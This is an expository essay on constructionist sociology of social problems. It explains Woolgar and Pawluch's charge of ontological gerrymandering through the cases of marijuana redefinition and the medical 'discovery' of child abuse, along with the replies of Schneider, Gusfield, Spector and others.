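# Ontological gerrymandering and the dispute between strict and contextual constructionism

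## How sociologists came to study social problems as claims

Constructionism is an approach in sociology that studies social problems as the result of people defining conditions as problems. A constructionist who studies child abuse or drink-driving asks who complained about it, in what terms, and how they persuaded journalists, officials or the public, and leaves measuring the harm to other specialists. The approach took shape in the United States in the 1970s, and sociologists have argued about its method for most of the time since. In 1985 the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch charged constructionists with ontological gerrymandering, which means drawing a line, usually without saying so, between what they doubt and what they accept as real. Strict constructionists have since tried to make no assertions about the conditions that claims describe, while contextual constructionists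 use evidence about those conditions and regard some assumptions as unavoidable. The dispute is hard to understand without knowing the older view against which constructionists defined themselves.

### Problems as harmful conditions

Best (2018), in *Constructionist Studies of Social Problems*, traces the phrase "the social problem" to the late nineteenth century, when it meant the relationship between capital and labour. Sociologists, then a new profession, soon began to use the plural, and many American departments taught a course in "Social Pathology" that covered a different social issue each week. By 1930 some had given the course the more modern title "Social Problems".

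The older title implied a theory. According to Edwin Lemert's encyclopedia entry *Social Problems*, the social pathologists borrowed a medical model: a society or one of its parts could develop abnormally, and an observer could diagnose the abnormality against a universal standard of health. The Great Depression and a growing awareness of cultural differences made that standard hard to defend. Sociologists turned to "social disorganization", and later to "dysfunctions", meaning practices that disrupt institutions or run counter to the needs of social life. Armand Mauss and Valerie Jenness, in a later entry under the same title, call such theories objectivist, meaning that they treat social problems as harmful conditions that experts can identify and measure, much as a doctor identifies a disease. Functionalists who thought society basically sound and Marxists who wanted to overthrow capitalism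 both held this view.

In a 1971 textbook, Robert Merton and Robert Nisbet gave an influential definition of a social problem as a significant discrepancy between widely shared social standards and the actual conditions of life (Ibarra and Adorjan 2018, *Costruzionismo sociale e problemi sociali*). The sociologist could then sort problems into manifest ones, which the public already recognised, latent ones, which it had missed, and spurious ones, which it was wrong to worry about. The scheme is attractive because it lets sociologists speak up about suffering that nobody has yet complained of, but it also makes them the judges of everyone else's complaints.

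Definitions of social problems varied by period and place, and objectivists had trouble explaining how a condition could be harmful in one setting and normal in another. Even a modest definition, such as conditions that harm large numbers of people, is hard to apply. Best and Harris (2013), in *Making Sense of Social Problems*, ask whether 1,000 people would be enough, or 100,000, or one per cent of a population, which in the United States means about three million. Harm is just as hard to establish. Some groups held that same-sex marriage undermined society and others that it steadied families and communities, and counting marriages could not settle the disagreement. Mauss and Jenness point out that sociology has no equivalent of the normal body temperature, 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit, that a doctor can use as a standard.

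In practice, the experts often supplied their own standard. When the sociologist C. Wright Mills reviewed the social pathology textbooks in 1943, he found the values of a Protestant, anti-urban middle class instead of a theory. Schneider revisits this critique in *The Challenges of Conceptualizing Social Problems*. In a much uglier case from medicine, the physician Samuel Cartwright described "drapetomania" in 1851, a supposed mental disease that made slaves run away. Scott Harris, in another of the *Social Problems* entries, uses the episode as an example of interpretation passing for diagnosis, since one could as easily have called slavery the problem and the wish to escape it normal.

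Mauss and Jenness add a historical argument. Witchcraft was a major social problem in seventeenth-century Massachusetts, though people now think that it never existed. Homosexuality once appeared in most social problems textbooks and in psychiatry's diagnostic manual, and civil rights law later came to protect it. Public concern also does not rise and fall with the conditions themselves. The United States officially recognised racial discrimination as a problem only after conditions for African Americans had begun to improve, and the government declared its war on drugs after drug and alcohol use had been falling for more than a decade. These cases make it hard to believe that the severity of a condition is enough to make it a recognised problem, but they leave open how much severity contributes.

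### From labelling to claims-making

Beginning in the 1920s, a number of sociologists wrote that social problems are what people think they are. Clarence Case proposed in 1924 that a social problem is a situation that strikes a large number of competent observers as needing collective remedy, but someone still had to decide how many observers were enough and who was competent. Willard Waller in the 1930s, and Richard Fuller and Richard Myers a few years later, gave more weight to values. They held that a condition became a social problem when people saw it as a threat to something they cherished. But Fuller and Myers also included in their definition an objective condition that a trained observer could verify, and they wanted to explain its causes.

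Two American sociologists, John Kitsuse and Malcolm Spector, thought this was a fatal compromise. In *Toward a Sociology of Social Problems*, Kitsuse and Spector (1973) identified ambiguities in how Merton's functionalism and the value-conflict view each related "objective conditions" to "social problem". The project had begun in a graduate seminar they taught together at Northwestern University. Spector recalled in an interview with Caniglia and Recchi (2018), in *What use is social problems theory?*, that the seminar aimed to explain why writers who started from what people think kept returning to studying conditions.

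Kitsuse brought an answer from the study of deviance, where he belonged to a group of sociologists known for labelling theory, which holds that deviance depends on how others react. In the best-known statement of the theory, published in 1963, Howard Becker argued that social groups create deviance by making rules and applying them to particular people, whom they label as outsiders. Becker nevertheless allowed for a "secret deviant", someone who breaks a rule without anybody noticing. If the label makes the deviant, it is hard to see how a person without the label can be one, unless the sociologist knows who the real deviants are and has done the labelling without saying so. Kitsuse rejected this exception and held that sociologists should study the reactions and treat deviance as something the people reacting impute to others. Prudence Rains, a student of both men, showed that a sociologist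 who writes about "reactions to mental illness" assumes that there is an illness, and can avoid the assumption by writing about "reactions that impute mental illness" instead.

Histories of constructionism usually treat another book, *The Social Construction of Reality*, published by Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann in 1966, as a major influence. Berger and Luckmann wanted the sociology of knowledge to turn from philosophies and grand ideas to what ordinary people take for knowledge and reality in daily life. Best credits their book with helping students of social problems get past their confusion over definitions. Spector disagreed, telling Caniglia and Recchi that he did not consider the book an important influence on his work and did not think he and Kitsuse had ever cited it. He was speaking from memory after forty years, but his account fits the argument he and Kitsuse made, which answers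 the puzzle of the secret deviant almost point by point. Berger and Luckmann probably had less influence on that argument than on its vocabulary and on other sociologists' readiness to accept it.

Spector and Kitsuse set out the full programme in *Constructing Social Problems* (1977). They announced on its first page that "there is not and never has been a sociology of social problems", and then redefined social problems as "the activities of individuals or groups making assertions of grievances and claims" about "some putative conditions". Under this definition, a social problem is something people do rather than a state of affairs. Claims-making means asserting that some condition is wrong and should be dealt with, and it includes petitions, boycotts, lawsuits and publicity campaigns. Sociologists can observe these claims directly, so they no longer have to count opinions or decide which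 observers are qualified.

A putative condition is one that people make claims about and whose existence the analyst neither affirms nor denies. Rains called "putative" "intentionally, even ostentatiously, careful talk", rather like "alleged". An analyst who uses the word commits to agnosticism, which means not judging, for the purposes of a study, whether the claims are true. Schneider (2018), in *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On*, stresses that this is a decision about what counts as data, not a denial of reality. The analyst studies a claim's viability, meaning whether and how people keep it going, rather than its validity. Spector and Kitsuse had no objection to other sociologists studying organised crime, but insisted that the "social problem of organized crime" was a separate subject with separate evidence. On their view, a sociologist who announces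 that some condition is or is not a real social problem becomes one of the claims-makers to be studied.

In the 1970s, American psychiatrists had to respond to charges that the Soviet Union was diagnosing political dissidents as mentally ill and putting them in hospital. In *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems*, Miller (2018) writes that Spector and Kitsuse used this case to argue that the analyst need not decide whether the charges were true. The analyst's task was to find out how the various groups became involved, what causes they alleged and what evidence they cited. Spector and Kitsuse also sketched a provisional "natural history" for comparing such cases. In it, claimants first persuade others that their concern is justified, and institutions then respond. Later the response itself draws complaints, and some of the dissatisfied build institutions of their own.

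### One complaint, different questions

Public drunkenness, an example from Best and Harris, shows what the change meant in practice. If a resident says at a town meeting that drunks have made the main street unbearable on Saturday nights, an objectivist wants to know how many drunks there are, what injuries and damage they cause, whether the numbers are rising, and which remedy would bring them down.

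A constructionist starts by asking who the resident is, whom the resident speaks for, and whether the resident presents drunkenness as a sin, a crime or an illness. The description matters because it tends to suggest the remedy, which might be prayer, prison or treatment. The constructionist would also follow what happens next, including whether the local paper runs the story, whether the council forms a committee, and whether people have dropped the subject by spring. If the resident cites arrest figures, the objectivist checks how well arrests measure drunkenness, while the constructionist asks who compiled the figures and how they help the resident's case. If a bar owner replies that Saturday nights have always been like this, the objectivist looks for old records to check, and the constructionist records the reply as a counter-claim.

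### Constructed does not mean false

Calling the resident's statement a claim can sound like doubting it, and the titles of early case studies, which described problems as "created" or "discovered" in inverted commas, did little to discourage that impression. Best describes a "vulgar constructionism" that equates what is socially constructed with false belief. People who think this way agree that abduction by UFOs is a socially constructed problem but insist that poverty is a genuine one. They assume that constructionists specialize in studying mass hysteria and collective delusion.

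Best replies that vulgar constructionists have misunderstood what constructionists do, and he is surely right. Poverty and UFO abductions are both social problems in the constructionist sense because people have made claims about both, whether or not anyone is poor or has met an alien. Even real poverty needs somebody to call it intolerable, propose that governments can do something about it and get a hearing, and in the United States it has moved on and off the national agenda. Harris (2010), in *What Is Constructionism?*, distinguishes two uses of the word "construct". Some sociologists mean that social forces produce a real state of affairs, as when they argue that schools produce disadvantage. Those who follow Spector and Kitsuse mean that people produce an interpretation, and they try to suspend both belief and disbelief, whereas vulgar constructionists forget to suspend disbelief.

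Debunking a claim is therefore different from explaining how people made it and why it spread. Debunking means showing that the claim is false or exaggerated, which requires some knowledge of the condition. Explaining the claim's history supposedly doesn't require that knowledge, and true claims have such a history as much as false ones do.

The programme of 1977 depends on sociologists being able to study claims about a condition while saying nothing about the condition itself. Its founders had not settled whether this is possible, and the constructionists' own best arguments put it in doubt. The war on drugs, for example, is striking because drug use had been falling for years when the government declared the war, but that is a statement about drug use. Without it, a sociologist has a declaration, some speeches and perhaps a few critics with statistics, but no gap between concern and condition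 to explain. The same is true of the observation that poverty dropped off the agenda while its incidence stayed the same. Ibarra and Adorjan concede that keeping objective conditions out of an analysis has proved easier to recommend than to do.

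## Marijuana and the 1985 critique

In *Constructing Social Problems*, the sociologists Spector and Kitsuse used American officials' changing definitions of marijuana to show how much an official definition can vary. "The nature of marijuana remained constant," they wrote on page 43, so "an explanation of the variation in definition must come from another source". On page 76, they wrote that whether the condition existed was "irrelevant to and outside our analysis". The two statements conflict, because saying that marijuana stayed the same is a claim about the drug itself.

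In *The Seductive Claim* (2009), Christensen quotes both passages while retelling the critique in Woolgar and Pawluch's *Ontological Gerrymandering* (1985). Pawluch supervised Christensen's thesis, so the account is probably close to Pawluch's own understanding of the argument. In American politics, to gerrymander is to redraw electoral districts so that one party wins more seats. Woolgar and Pawluch thought that constructionists also drew a boundary to suit themselves when they presented other people's statements about a condition as claims and their own as fact.

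### The constancy premise

Woolgar and Pawluch called their approach an "ethnography of argument", according to Puddephatt (2021), in *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker?*. They read the constructionist case studies much as an anthropologist might observe a village, looking for moves that the authors kept repeating. Applied to marijuana, the pattern they found runs like this:

1. The author names a condition, in this case the use of marijuana.
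2. The author shows that people have defined it in different ways at different times.
3. The author states or implies that the condition itself stayed the same.
4. The author concludes that the definition changed because of the people doing the defining, and points to their interests or institutions.

The constancy premise is the assertion that a condition stayed the same while its definition changed. An official definition depends on the condition and on everything else that might influence it, including officials' interests, medical knowledge and newspaper opinion. If the definition changes while the condition stays the same, some other factor must have changed. But if nobody knows whether the condition changed, a new definition doesn't show whether other factors did, because marijuana could have become more dangerous, and that alone could have led to the new definition. The conclusion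 that other factors changed therefore depends on the constancy premise, which an analyst who has promised to say nothing about conditions is not entitled to assert.

The premise that a condition has not changed is easy to miss when it is obviously true. Christensen imagines a society whose beliefs about Martians on Earth have changed. A sociologist who credits the change to social processes has assumed that no Martians arrived in the meantime, and that none left if they were here already. Few readers would object, but this is still an assumption about the actual number of Martians on Earth.

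Constructionists also use a variation on this argument, in which the condition does change but in the wrong direction to explain the concern. Puddephatt mentions authors who argued that alarm about car crashes and teenage drinking had grown although the actual trends gave no reason for it. The story of the war on drugs has the same form. A falling trend is in one respect safer to argue from than a constant condition, because a small error in the figures could hide a rise behind an apparently flat line, but only a large error could make a rise look like a clear fall. But the sociologist now has to rely on figures, and constructionists are usually interested in how and why agencies produce them. It is awkward to present police statistics as a rhetorical device in one chapter and then rely on them in the next. Kitsuse had published a critique of official statistics before he turned to social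 problems, as Spector reminded Caniglia and Recchi.

Woolgar and Pawluch allowed that some of these lapses came from carelessness, which a stricter author could avoid. Their more serious charge was that the lapses were inherent in the logic of constructionist explanation. Their recurrence gives this charge some support. Schneider points out that Spector and Kitsuse made a similar mistake about tonsils on the same pages as the marijuana example, and admits to having made it too in work from that period. These writers had thought unusually hard about how to avoid assertions about conditions, but still made them when they wanted to explain why a definition had changed.

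### Whether marijuana stayed the same

The "nature" of marijuana could mean the plant species, the amount of THC (the main intoxicating compound) in the part that people smoke, or the drug's effects on its users. One can change without the others, since growers can breed a stronger plant without creating a new species, and people can feel stronger effects by smoking more of the same plant. Spector and Kitsuse's sentence is plausible if they meant the plant, but officials were presumably more concerned with the effects.

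Woolgar acknowledges in a footnote to *The Value of Strident Agnosticism* (2022) that the marijuana example has lost some of its force, because people now say that hydroponic cultivation has made the drug stronger since the 1970s. Puddephatt adds that growers worked to raise the THC content and that some marijuana contained other drugs, which may have given health authorities better reason to worry. He concludes that the objective reality of marijuana probably did change.

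None of this refutes what Spector and Kitsuse wrote. Their 1977 book described earlier decades, when officials could not have been reacting to plants grown later. But the later history does show that whether marijuana stays constant is an empirical question. A sociologist could be right to assume constancy for one period and wrong to assume it for the next, and would need potency data to know the difference.

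Sociologists continued to use the premise for the later period. A post on The Society Pages, a sociology website, discussed a Pew survey that had found, for the first time, a majority of Americans in favour of legalising marijuana. According to the post, the drug "has changed relatively little in the last forty years" despite "some notable genetic and cultivation advances", whereas perceptions of it had shifted. Those advances make the claim of little change hard to accept without measurements, and the post's lesson about shifting perceptions depends on that claim. Perceptions may well have shifted for reasons unrelated to potency, particularly since a stronger drug would more naturally have led to calls for tighter laws, but this argument also relies on information about the drug.

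Best thinks the objection is overdone. He argues that chemists assume the elements do not change and astronomers assume the moon's orbit does not, and that such assumptions are rarely the point of their work. He sees no reason why sociologists should be the only scientists who may not hold something constant. This is a good defence of sociologists who, like Best, are willing to make assumptions about conditions. It is a weaker defence of Spector and Kitsuse, because chemists have no rule that puts the existence of the elements outside their analysis, and they can test the assumption when somebody questions it.

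The example of the moon raises a further difficulty, which would remain even if marijuana had never changed. Astronomers' accounts of the moon's orbit changed a great deal between antiquity and the eighteenth century, while the orbit stayed very nearly the same, largely because astronomers observed it more carefully and calculated better. In the same way, doctors might learn something new about an unchanged drug, and officials might redefine it as a result. The constancy premise does not rule out such a discovery. Spector and Kitsuse could reply that "another source" covers discovery too, since learning is something that people do. That is fair, but readers of constructionist studies usually take away a much stronger conclusion, that interests and institutions produced the change. To reach that conclusion, a sociologist would also have to show that new evidence about the drug did not matter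 much, which involves judging that evidence.

Puddephatt also considers how Bruno Latour, a French sociologist who counted objects as well as people among the makers of facts, might have treated the example. Latour would probably have denied that marijuana stayed the same. It became a public nuisance, a part of rebellious music and politics, and a subject of medical research, and on Latour's view these new connections meant it was no longer quite the same thing. This avoids the inconsistency, since the analyst no longer contrasts a fixed drug with a changing definition, but it also gives up the original explanation. If new attitudes towards marijuana are part of the change in marijuana, the analyst cannot cite that change as a separate cause of the attitudes. Nor can the analyst argue that the drug stayed the same and that the cause must therefore lie elsewhere.

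### Explaining definitions without the premise

A sociologist can avoid the premise by comparing definitions that people hold at the same time. People who call marijuana a menace and people who call it harmless in the same year are talking about whatever marijuana is on sale then, so the sociologist doesn't need to ask whether the drug has changed. Goode took this approach in *Marijuana and the Politics of Reality*. He argued that the controversy was mainly political and that people's views on marijuana largely followed from their existing ideological commitments. Both sides sincerely believed the scientific findings they cited, but they had chosen those findings to support positions they already held.

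Much of this argument requires no assertion about marijuana. To test it, a sociologist could ask people about the drug and about other political questions, and check whether their answers correlate. If they do, prior ideology is a reasonable explanation for what people believe about the drug, whether or not it is dangerous.

The comparison still assumes the two sides are disagreeing about the same thing. A hospital doctor may be thinking of heavy users who have come in for treatment, while a student may be thinking of friends who smoke at weekends. Each could be right about the people they know. To say that they hold rival definitions of one condition, the sociologist has to decide that the differences between these groups of users do not matter. That is also a decision about the condition, though a more modest one than saying it stayed the same for decades.

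It is also possible that one side is right. Goode wrote that scientific truth or falsity seemed to have little or no effect on the positions people took. A sociologist could support this by showing that people ignored findings they disliked. But if the evidence at the time was thin and contradictory, it is unsurprising that it settled nothing, and better evidence might have changed the same people's minds. To tell whether people followed ideology despite good evidence or because they lacked it, a sociologist has to judge how good the evidence was.

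The larger limitation is that the comparison covers only one year. Spector and Kitsuse wanted to know why officials had replaced one definition with another, and a disagreement between conservatives and liberals about marijuana in a particular year does not explain why the official position changed when it did.

A sociologist can study how the definition changed. For example, a researcher might find a memorandum in which an agency proposed a new definition of marijuana and noted that the old one was weakening its support in Congress. The note would be good evidence that the agency's interests contributed to the change, and the researcher could use it without testing any marijuana. But the note would not show that the drug had stayed the same, or that a change in the drug had played no part. This kind of research is close to what Spector and Kitsuse recommended for the dispute over Soviet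 psychiatry.

The researcher could also treat the drug's constancy as one of the claims. If officials on both sides of a dispute said that marijuana was the same drug it had always been, an agnostic can report that they said so and study how they used the point. But the agnostic cannot use their agreement as a premise, because they might all have been mistaken. A conditional statement such as "if the drug did not change, then something else explains the new definition" is consistent with agnosticism, but it leaves the reader to find out whether the condition holds.

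Much of the constructionist argument therefore survives without the constancy premise. Sociologists can still describe how a definition changed, show that people with different commitments favoured different definitions, and identify interests that contributed to the outcome. But they can no longer say that the explanation "must" lie outside the condition. This would be a small loss for many studies, though a larger one for those whose main appeal is the claim that only the definition had changed.

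### Doubting facts but not interests

An analyst who drops the constancy premise still has to make other assumptions to explain the definition. Woolgar had made this point about his own field several years earlier. He came to McGill University in Montreal in 1979 as a visiting professor from England, where he studied how scientists produce knowledge. McGill asked him to teach an undergraduate course on social problems while Spector was on leave, with Pawluch, then a graduate student, as his teaching assistant. Woolgar recalls that publishers sent him textbooks on abortion, crime and drug use, and that nearly all of them started from an accepted definition of the problem. The constructionist literature was more familiar to him because it had many of the same strengths and weaknesses as the sociology of science.

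Constructionism was gaining ground in the sociology of science at the time. Woolgar and Latour had just published *Laboratory Life* (1979), a study of how scientists in a laboratory construct facts. Another group followed the "strong programme", which the sociologist David Bloor had set out in 1976. They held that sociologists should give the same kinds of social explanation for true and false scientific beliefs, and often explained a scientist's views by the interests of some social group. In a 1981 article, Woolgar objected that they presented a scientist's account of nature as one of several possible constructions, but their own account of the scientist's interests as a plain description. He later summarized early science studies as "wanting its ontological cake and eating it too".

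Woolgar calls the 1981 article the germ of the argument about social problems. That article concentrates on the sociologists of science, who had taken the cause as fact, and the 1985 article on Spector and Kitsuse, who took the unchanging condition as fact. A typical study of a social problem makes both assumptions. Suppose a sociologist says marijuana was redefined because an agency wanted a larger budget. The agency's director would probably say its only interest was public health, while a rival agency might accuse the director of empire-building. These are competing claims about a motive, just as statements about the drug are competing claims about its dangers. A sociologist who stays neutral about the drug but sides with the rival about the motive has still drawn a boundary between what to doubt and what to accept.

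Evidence about interests may be better than evidence about a drug's effects, and sociologists are better trained to assess it. They can interpret a budget request more easily than a study of memory loss. This seems a good reason to draw the boundary there, but it is based on expertise and evidence, and an objectivist could give a similar reason for trusting a pharmacologist.

Woolgar and Latour applied the argument to the subtitle of their own book, *Laboratory Life*. In 1979 it was "the social construction of scientific facts", and in the 1986 edition they dropped the word "social". They and others in the field had come to think that people also construct "the social", and that sociologists should not treat it as a ready-made cause of everything else.

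Christensen goes further, arguing that a sociologist who reports that a senator made a certain speech on a certain day claims to know that the speech took place, who gave it and what it meant. Constructionists are therefore "second order claimsmakers", people who make claims about claims. Even the most cautious constructionist has to accept some facts of this kind, because without them there would be nothing to study. Puddephatt notes that Woolgar and Pawluch seem to accept them too, since they write as though other people exist, share a language and make claims about the world.

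### Three aims, of which readers noticed one

Woolgar and Pawluch had three aims, which Puddephatt and Schneider describe in similar terms. The first was to describe how constructionists build a persuasive argument, and Schneider remarks that the result can be read as a handbook for writing one. The second was to show that this practice was inconsistent with what constructionists said about their method. The third was to ask whether anyone could explain social life without doing something similar. Woolgar and Pawluch suspected not, and wrote that the inconsistencies were "pervasive features of all attempts to explain social phenomena".

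Puddephatt observes that most critics concentrated on the inconsistency and tried to find ways around it. The title probably encouraged them, since gerrymandering is cheating. An author can also hope to correct an inconsistency by choosing words more carefully. But if every explanation has the same problem, more careful wording will only move the boundary.

Every explanation takes some things for granted in order to explain others, so Woolgar and Pawluch's claim about all explanations is plausible if it means only that they are selective. But selectivity is inconsistent only for someone who has committed to not being selective in that way. Woolgar and Pawluch had shown that constructionists were breaking such a commitment. Their case against other social scientists was weaker, because most of them had never made it. For example, a criminologist who measures the strength of marijuana in 1950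 and 1970, finds no difference and looks for another explanation of the new laws may be wrong, but has not broken a rule of criminology.

The sociologist Andrew Abbott gave a less flattering account of the critique. He argued that academics often make room for themselves by taking a more extreme position than their colleagues, and that Woolgar and Pawluch had done this by being more constructionist than the constructionists. Puddephatt grants that Abbott is probably partly right, but thinks the article offered a new way of seeing an old dispute and forced people to improve their methods. Both accounts could be true, because Abbott's explanation works equally well whether or not the argument is sound.

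### The first replies

Joseph Schneider, Joseph Gusfield and Stephen Pfohl, whose history of child abuse was among the studies criticized, replied in 1985. Schneider defended agnosticism, adding that constructionists believe in a real world like everybody else. On this view, the marijuana sentence was a mistake in applying a sound method. Schneider still held this position in 2018, when he described agnosticism about conditions as a way of managing a dilemma that nobody can solve. He also considered whether agnosticism might itself be a kind of gerrymandering, since it treats claims as real but does not do the same for conditions. He answered that many quantitative sociologists ignore how people construct meanings, that their theories entitle them to do so, and that constructionists are equally entitled to leave out conditions.

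This is convincing as a defence of choosing a subject. A historian of medicine may write about patients' letters without diagnosing the patients. But explaining why the letters became more anxious after a certain date is harder, because the disease may have become worse. Schneider can avoid this difficulty by asking only how people made and sustained their claims, and that may often be enough. Christensen reviewed Schneider's proposal and later ones, found none of them satisfying, and thought the problem could not be solved.

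Gusfield was much less troubled. He had studied how Americans came to see drink-driving as a public problem, and he did not object to sociologists disputing claims they knew to be false. Some facts, he wrote, "are so radiant that they shine unaided through the foggy miasma" of communication. He admitted that this was inconsistent with the idea that truth is a matter of definition, but considered the inconsistency minor. He thought constructionism was valuable because it made people question facts they took for granted, and that a "preoccupation with the logic of theory" contributed little to that. He called Woolgar and Pawluch's kind of sociology a dead end.

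Gusfield was right that a study can be valuable despite a flaw in its stated theory. If marijuana did stay the same, saying so does not weaken a history of its changing definitions, even if the author had promised not to. His remark about radiant facts is less helpful, since he gave no way of recognising them. Officials who believed that marijuana drove people mad would presumably have thought their own evidence just as clear. The constancy of marijuana also looked so obvious that Spector and Kitsuse, who were unusually careful, asserted it in a book that told sociologists to leave such statements out. The claim may well have been true for the period they had in mind, but it would have seemed just as obvious to a writer repeating it forty years later, when it would have been much harder to defend.

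Woolgar and Pawluch answered their critics later in 1985, in a short article, *How Shall We Move Beyond Constructivism?* By Woolgar's later summary, they had not meant simply to scold sociologists of social problems for an error, because that would have implied a better way. This fits their suspicion that all explanations are selective, but it was an odd position to defend after giving their original paper such an accusing title. It also left their readers with little to do, since they had asked what an argument free from ontological gerrymandering would look like but did not supply one.

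### Getting on with research

Spector took the lack of a better way as permission to carry on. He told Caniglia and Recchi that he admired how closely Woolgar and Pawluch had read the case studies, and that as he read their article he had "the sinking feeling that we might have to pack our bags". He was relieved to find that on the last page they called the gerrymandering "inevitable and unavoidable". "Their point was essentially philosophical, but we are not philosophers," he said. In his view, sociologists use tools they know are flawed, whereas philosophers who wait until they have solved every conceptual problem never get to do any research. He advised young sociologists to ignore the critical literature altogether.

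He also explained the lapses by the weak position of constructionists in the 1970s, who were young, few and not well respected. McGill turned Spector down for tenure in the year that *Constructing Social Problems* came out. Many constructionists, he suggested, put "reasonable" statements about conditions into otherwise impeccable studies to please department chairs, deans and editors. This may be true of some case studies, where a remark about the real extent of a problem could have reassured a nervous editor. It doesn't explain the sentence about marijuana well, because Spector and Kitsuse used that sentence as a premise and drew their conclusion from it with a "therefore". Kitsuse also seems unlikely to have written it to please a dean, since Spector says in the same interview that Kitsuse "made no attempt to be reasonable".

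Spector's advice is also not entirely consistent. He told researchers not to read the critics, but also to avoid the kind of statement that Woolgar and Pawluch had criticised, which is harder to do without reading them. Still, he had a point about priorities. A sociologist can learn a lot about how an agency redefined a drug without settling what anyone can know about the drug, and a field that published only essays on its own method would soon have little to write about.

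By 2022 the original article had 935 citations. Woolgar had by then come to agree with Spector that the problem would not go away. He wrote that ontological gerrymandering is unavoidable in sociology because sociologists always apply their scepticism selectively, and that looking for a solution is a mistake. But he disagreed with Spector about what should follow. A colleague had told him that, after the debates of the 1980s and 1990s, constructionists "ultimately got on with things", and Woolgar disliked the implication that the critique had been a distraction. He thought sociology's main task was to keep showing that things could be otherwise. He recommended a "strident agnosticism", a refusal to accept any one definition as final. He described it as an attitude more than a method, and did not expect anyone to achieve it completely.

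Woolgar expected critics to say that this neglects real problems such as environmental crises. He replied that conventional sociology had solved none of them, and that a better understanding of how people come to see them as problems might help. The reply is not very strong, since the failure of one approach does not show that another will do better. A sociologist who keeps every definition open will also struggle to finish an explanation. To explain why officials redefined marijuana, the sociologist must at some point accept that a document is genuine or that a motive was real.

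Puddephatt draws almost the opposite lesson. He starts from the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, who held that the meaning of an object emerges from its relations with other objects and with people's actions, and that a fixed reality cannot be separated from people's ideas about it. Puddephatt argues that sociologists cannot avoid making objective claims about the social world, so they should accept that they are claims-makers and take responsibility for what they assert. He believes this would free constructionist research from ontological gerrymandering. It would remove the pretence of neutrality, but sociologists who openly make claims would still have to choose which ones to make and which to question.

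However, much of Woolgar and Pawluch's complaint was that constructionists drew the boundary without saying so, and that part is easy to fix. Spector and Kitsuse could have written that, as far as they knew, the marijuana people smoked was about as strong in the 1960s as in the 1930s, and that their explanation would be in doubt if it was not. Readers could then have asked for the evidence. Such a sentence would still break the rule against making assertions about conditions, just as clearly as the one they published.

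## Child abuse and the question of an unchanged condition

Child abuse, another case that Woolgar and Pawluch examined, is harder to compare across time than marijuana, which a laboratory can test. Much of the abuse happens in private, and people disagree about which acts count as abuse. In 1977 the sociologist Stephen Pfohl published *The "Discovery" of Child Abuse*. He argued that adults had beaten children for centuries, but that child abuse was new as a form of deviance with its own diagnosis and laws. He wanted to know why doctors made this discovery, and why they made it in the middle of the twentieth century.

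### Hidden fractures and reporting laws

Pfohl started with earlier American reforms. Nineteenth-century reformers opened houses of refuge for poor and neglected children and founded societies for the prevention of cruelty to children, and juvenile courts followed around 1900. Pfohl thought these reformers had mainly wanted to keep such children from becoming criminals and had done little to mark the parents who beat them as deviant. In his account, doctors later gave abusive parents that label.

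Doctors took a long time to recognize child abuse. In 1860 the French forensic doctor Ambroise Tardieu published a study of the cruel treatment of children. He described 32 cases, 18 of them fatal, according to *Pennsylvania*, ATrain Education's course on child abuse for health workers. In 1946 the American radiologist John Caffey reported on six infants who had both bleeding around the brain and unexplained fractures. Several of the papers that followed, listed by the medical humanities journal Hektoen International (2022), had cautious titles. Frederic Silverman wrote of "unrecognized skeletal trauma" in 1953, and two years later Paul Woolley and William Evans wrote of lesions "resembling those of traumatic origin".

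Henry Kempe, a Denver paediatrician, was blunter. In 1962 he published "The Battered-Child Syndrome" in the journal of the American Medical Association with Silverman, the psychiatrist Brandt Steele and two other colleagues. In their survey, 71 hospitals reported 302 cases in a single year; 33 of the children had died and 85 had permanent brain injuries. Also in 1962, Kempe urged the federal Children's Bureau to back laws that would make doctors report their suspicions. Four states passed such laws in 1963, and by 1967 every state had one, usually after paediatricians had lobbied for it. Services for the children lagged behind, and in 1967 Vincent De Francis, an early leader in child protection, complained that no state had a programme large enough for the cases people were already reporting.

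Pfohl's explanation, as Puddephatt summarises it, depends on how close different doctors were to parents. Ordinary physicians were too close to parents to accuse them, and did not want to get involved in domestic and legal quarrels. Paediatric radiologists, paediatricians and psychiatrists had weaker ties to families and more to gain professionally from a new diagnosis. Because their research was medical rather than legal, they could also discuss beatings without facing the legal obstacles that had kept others quiet.

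Kempe, Silverman and Steele, who co-wrote the 1962 paper, came from the three specialties Pfohl named, which fits this account well. The philosopher Ian Hacking (1999) reports in *The Social Construction of What?* that the Denver doctors later said they had deliberately avoided the broad label "physical abuse" because they feared that conservative colleagues would not put up with it. They began with children of three and under, whom nobody could claim to be disciplining. This is good evidence that medical politics shaped the category. The claim about weak ties is less convincing for paediatricians, who deal with parents every day, although those in a large hospital probably know them less well than a family doctor does.

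### How much Pfohl had to assume

Woolgar and Pawluch found the premise of an unchanged condition in the contrast between the long-standing practice of beating children and its new label. According to Puddephatt, Pfohl held that child beating "had not changed over a great deal of time", so the change of label needed a social explanation.

Part of Pfohl's argument needed only a weaker premise. To argue that beatings do not produce public alarm by themselves, he had to show only that many children were beaten before 1962 and that few people were alarmed. Tardieu's cases partly support this, even if beatings were somewhat rarer in 1860 than in 1960. But Pfohl also wanted to explain the timing. If parents had become more violent in the 1950s, the radiologists might simply have noticed the increase, and nobody had figures that could rule this out. An analyst can often show that a condition existed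 earlier, but needs much better records to show that it stayed level.

Historians have not agreed on the direction of change. Hacking contrasts the psychohistorian Lloyd deMause, who thought that children were treated worse the further back one looks, with Philippe Ariès, who thought that earlier centuries had allowed children a freer and franker life. They drew opposite conclusions from some of the same evidence, including a court doctor's account of the childhood of Louis XIII. If deMause was right, concern about abuse arose after conditions had improved, and Pfohl had a stronger case than he knew. If Ariès was right, people in earlier centuries had such a different idea of a child that it is hard to say what one would be comparing. Jenks, in *The abuse of childhood*, similarly argues that childhood as a social status has varied through history along with how people understood it.

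The date of the discovery is also in dispute. The historian Linda Gordon, in *Child Abuse, Gender, and the Myth of Family Independence*, dates it to the 1870s, when Americans first treated cruelty to children as a widespread social problem. By 1880 there were 33 societies against it in the United States and 15 elsewhere. Pleck (1987), in *Protecting the Innocents*, traces the first of them to 1874 and the case of Mary Ellen, a mistreated girl in New York, and counts 494 American societies forty years later. Even the 1870s may be a little late, since according to Bunk's *Origins of Child Protection*, Henry Bergh, who founded the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1866, had already turned down repeated appeals to help children before then, and the press attacked him for it.

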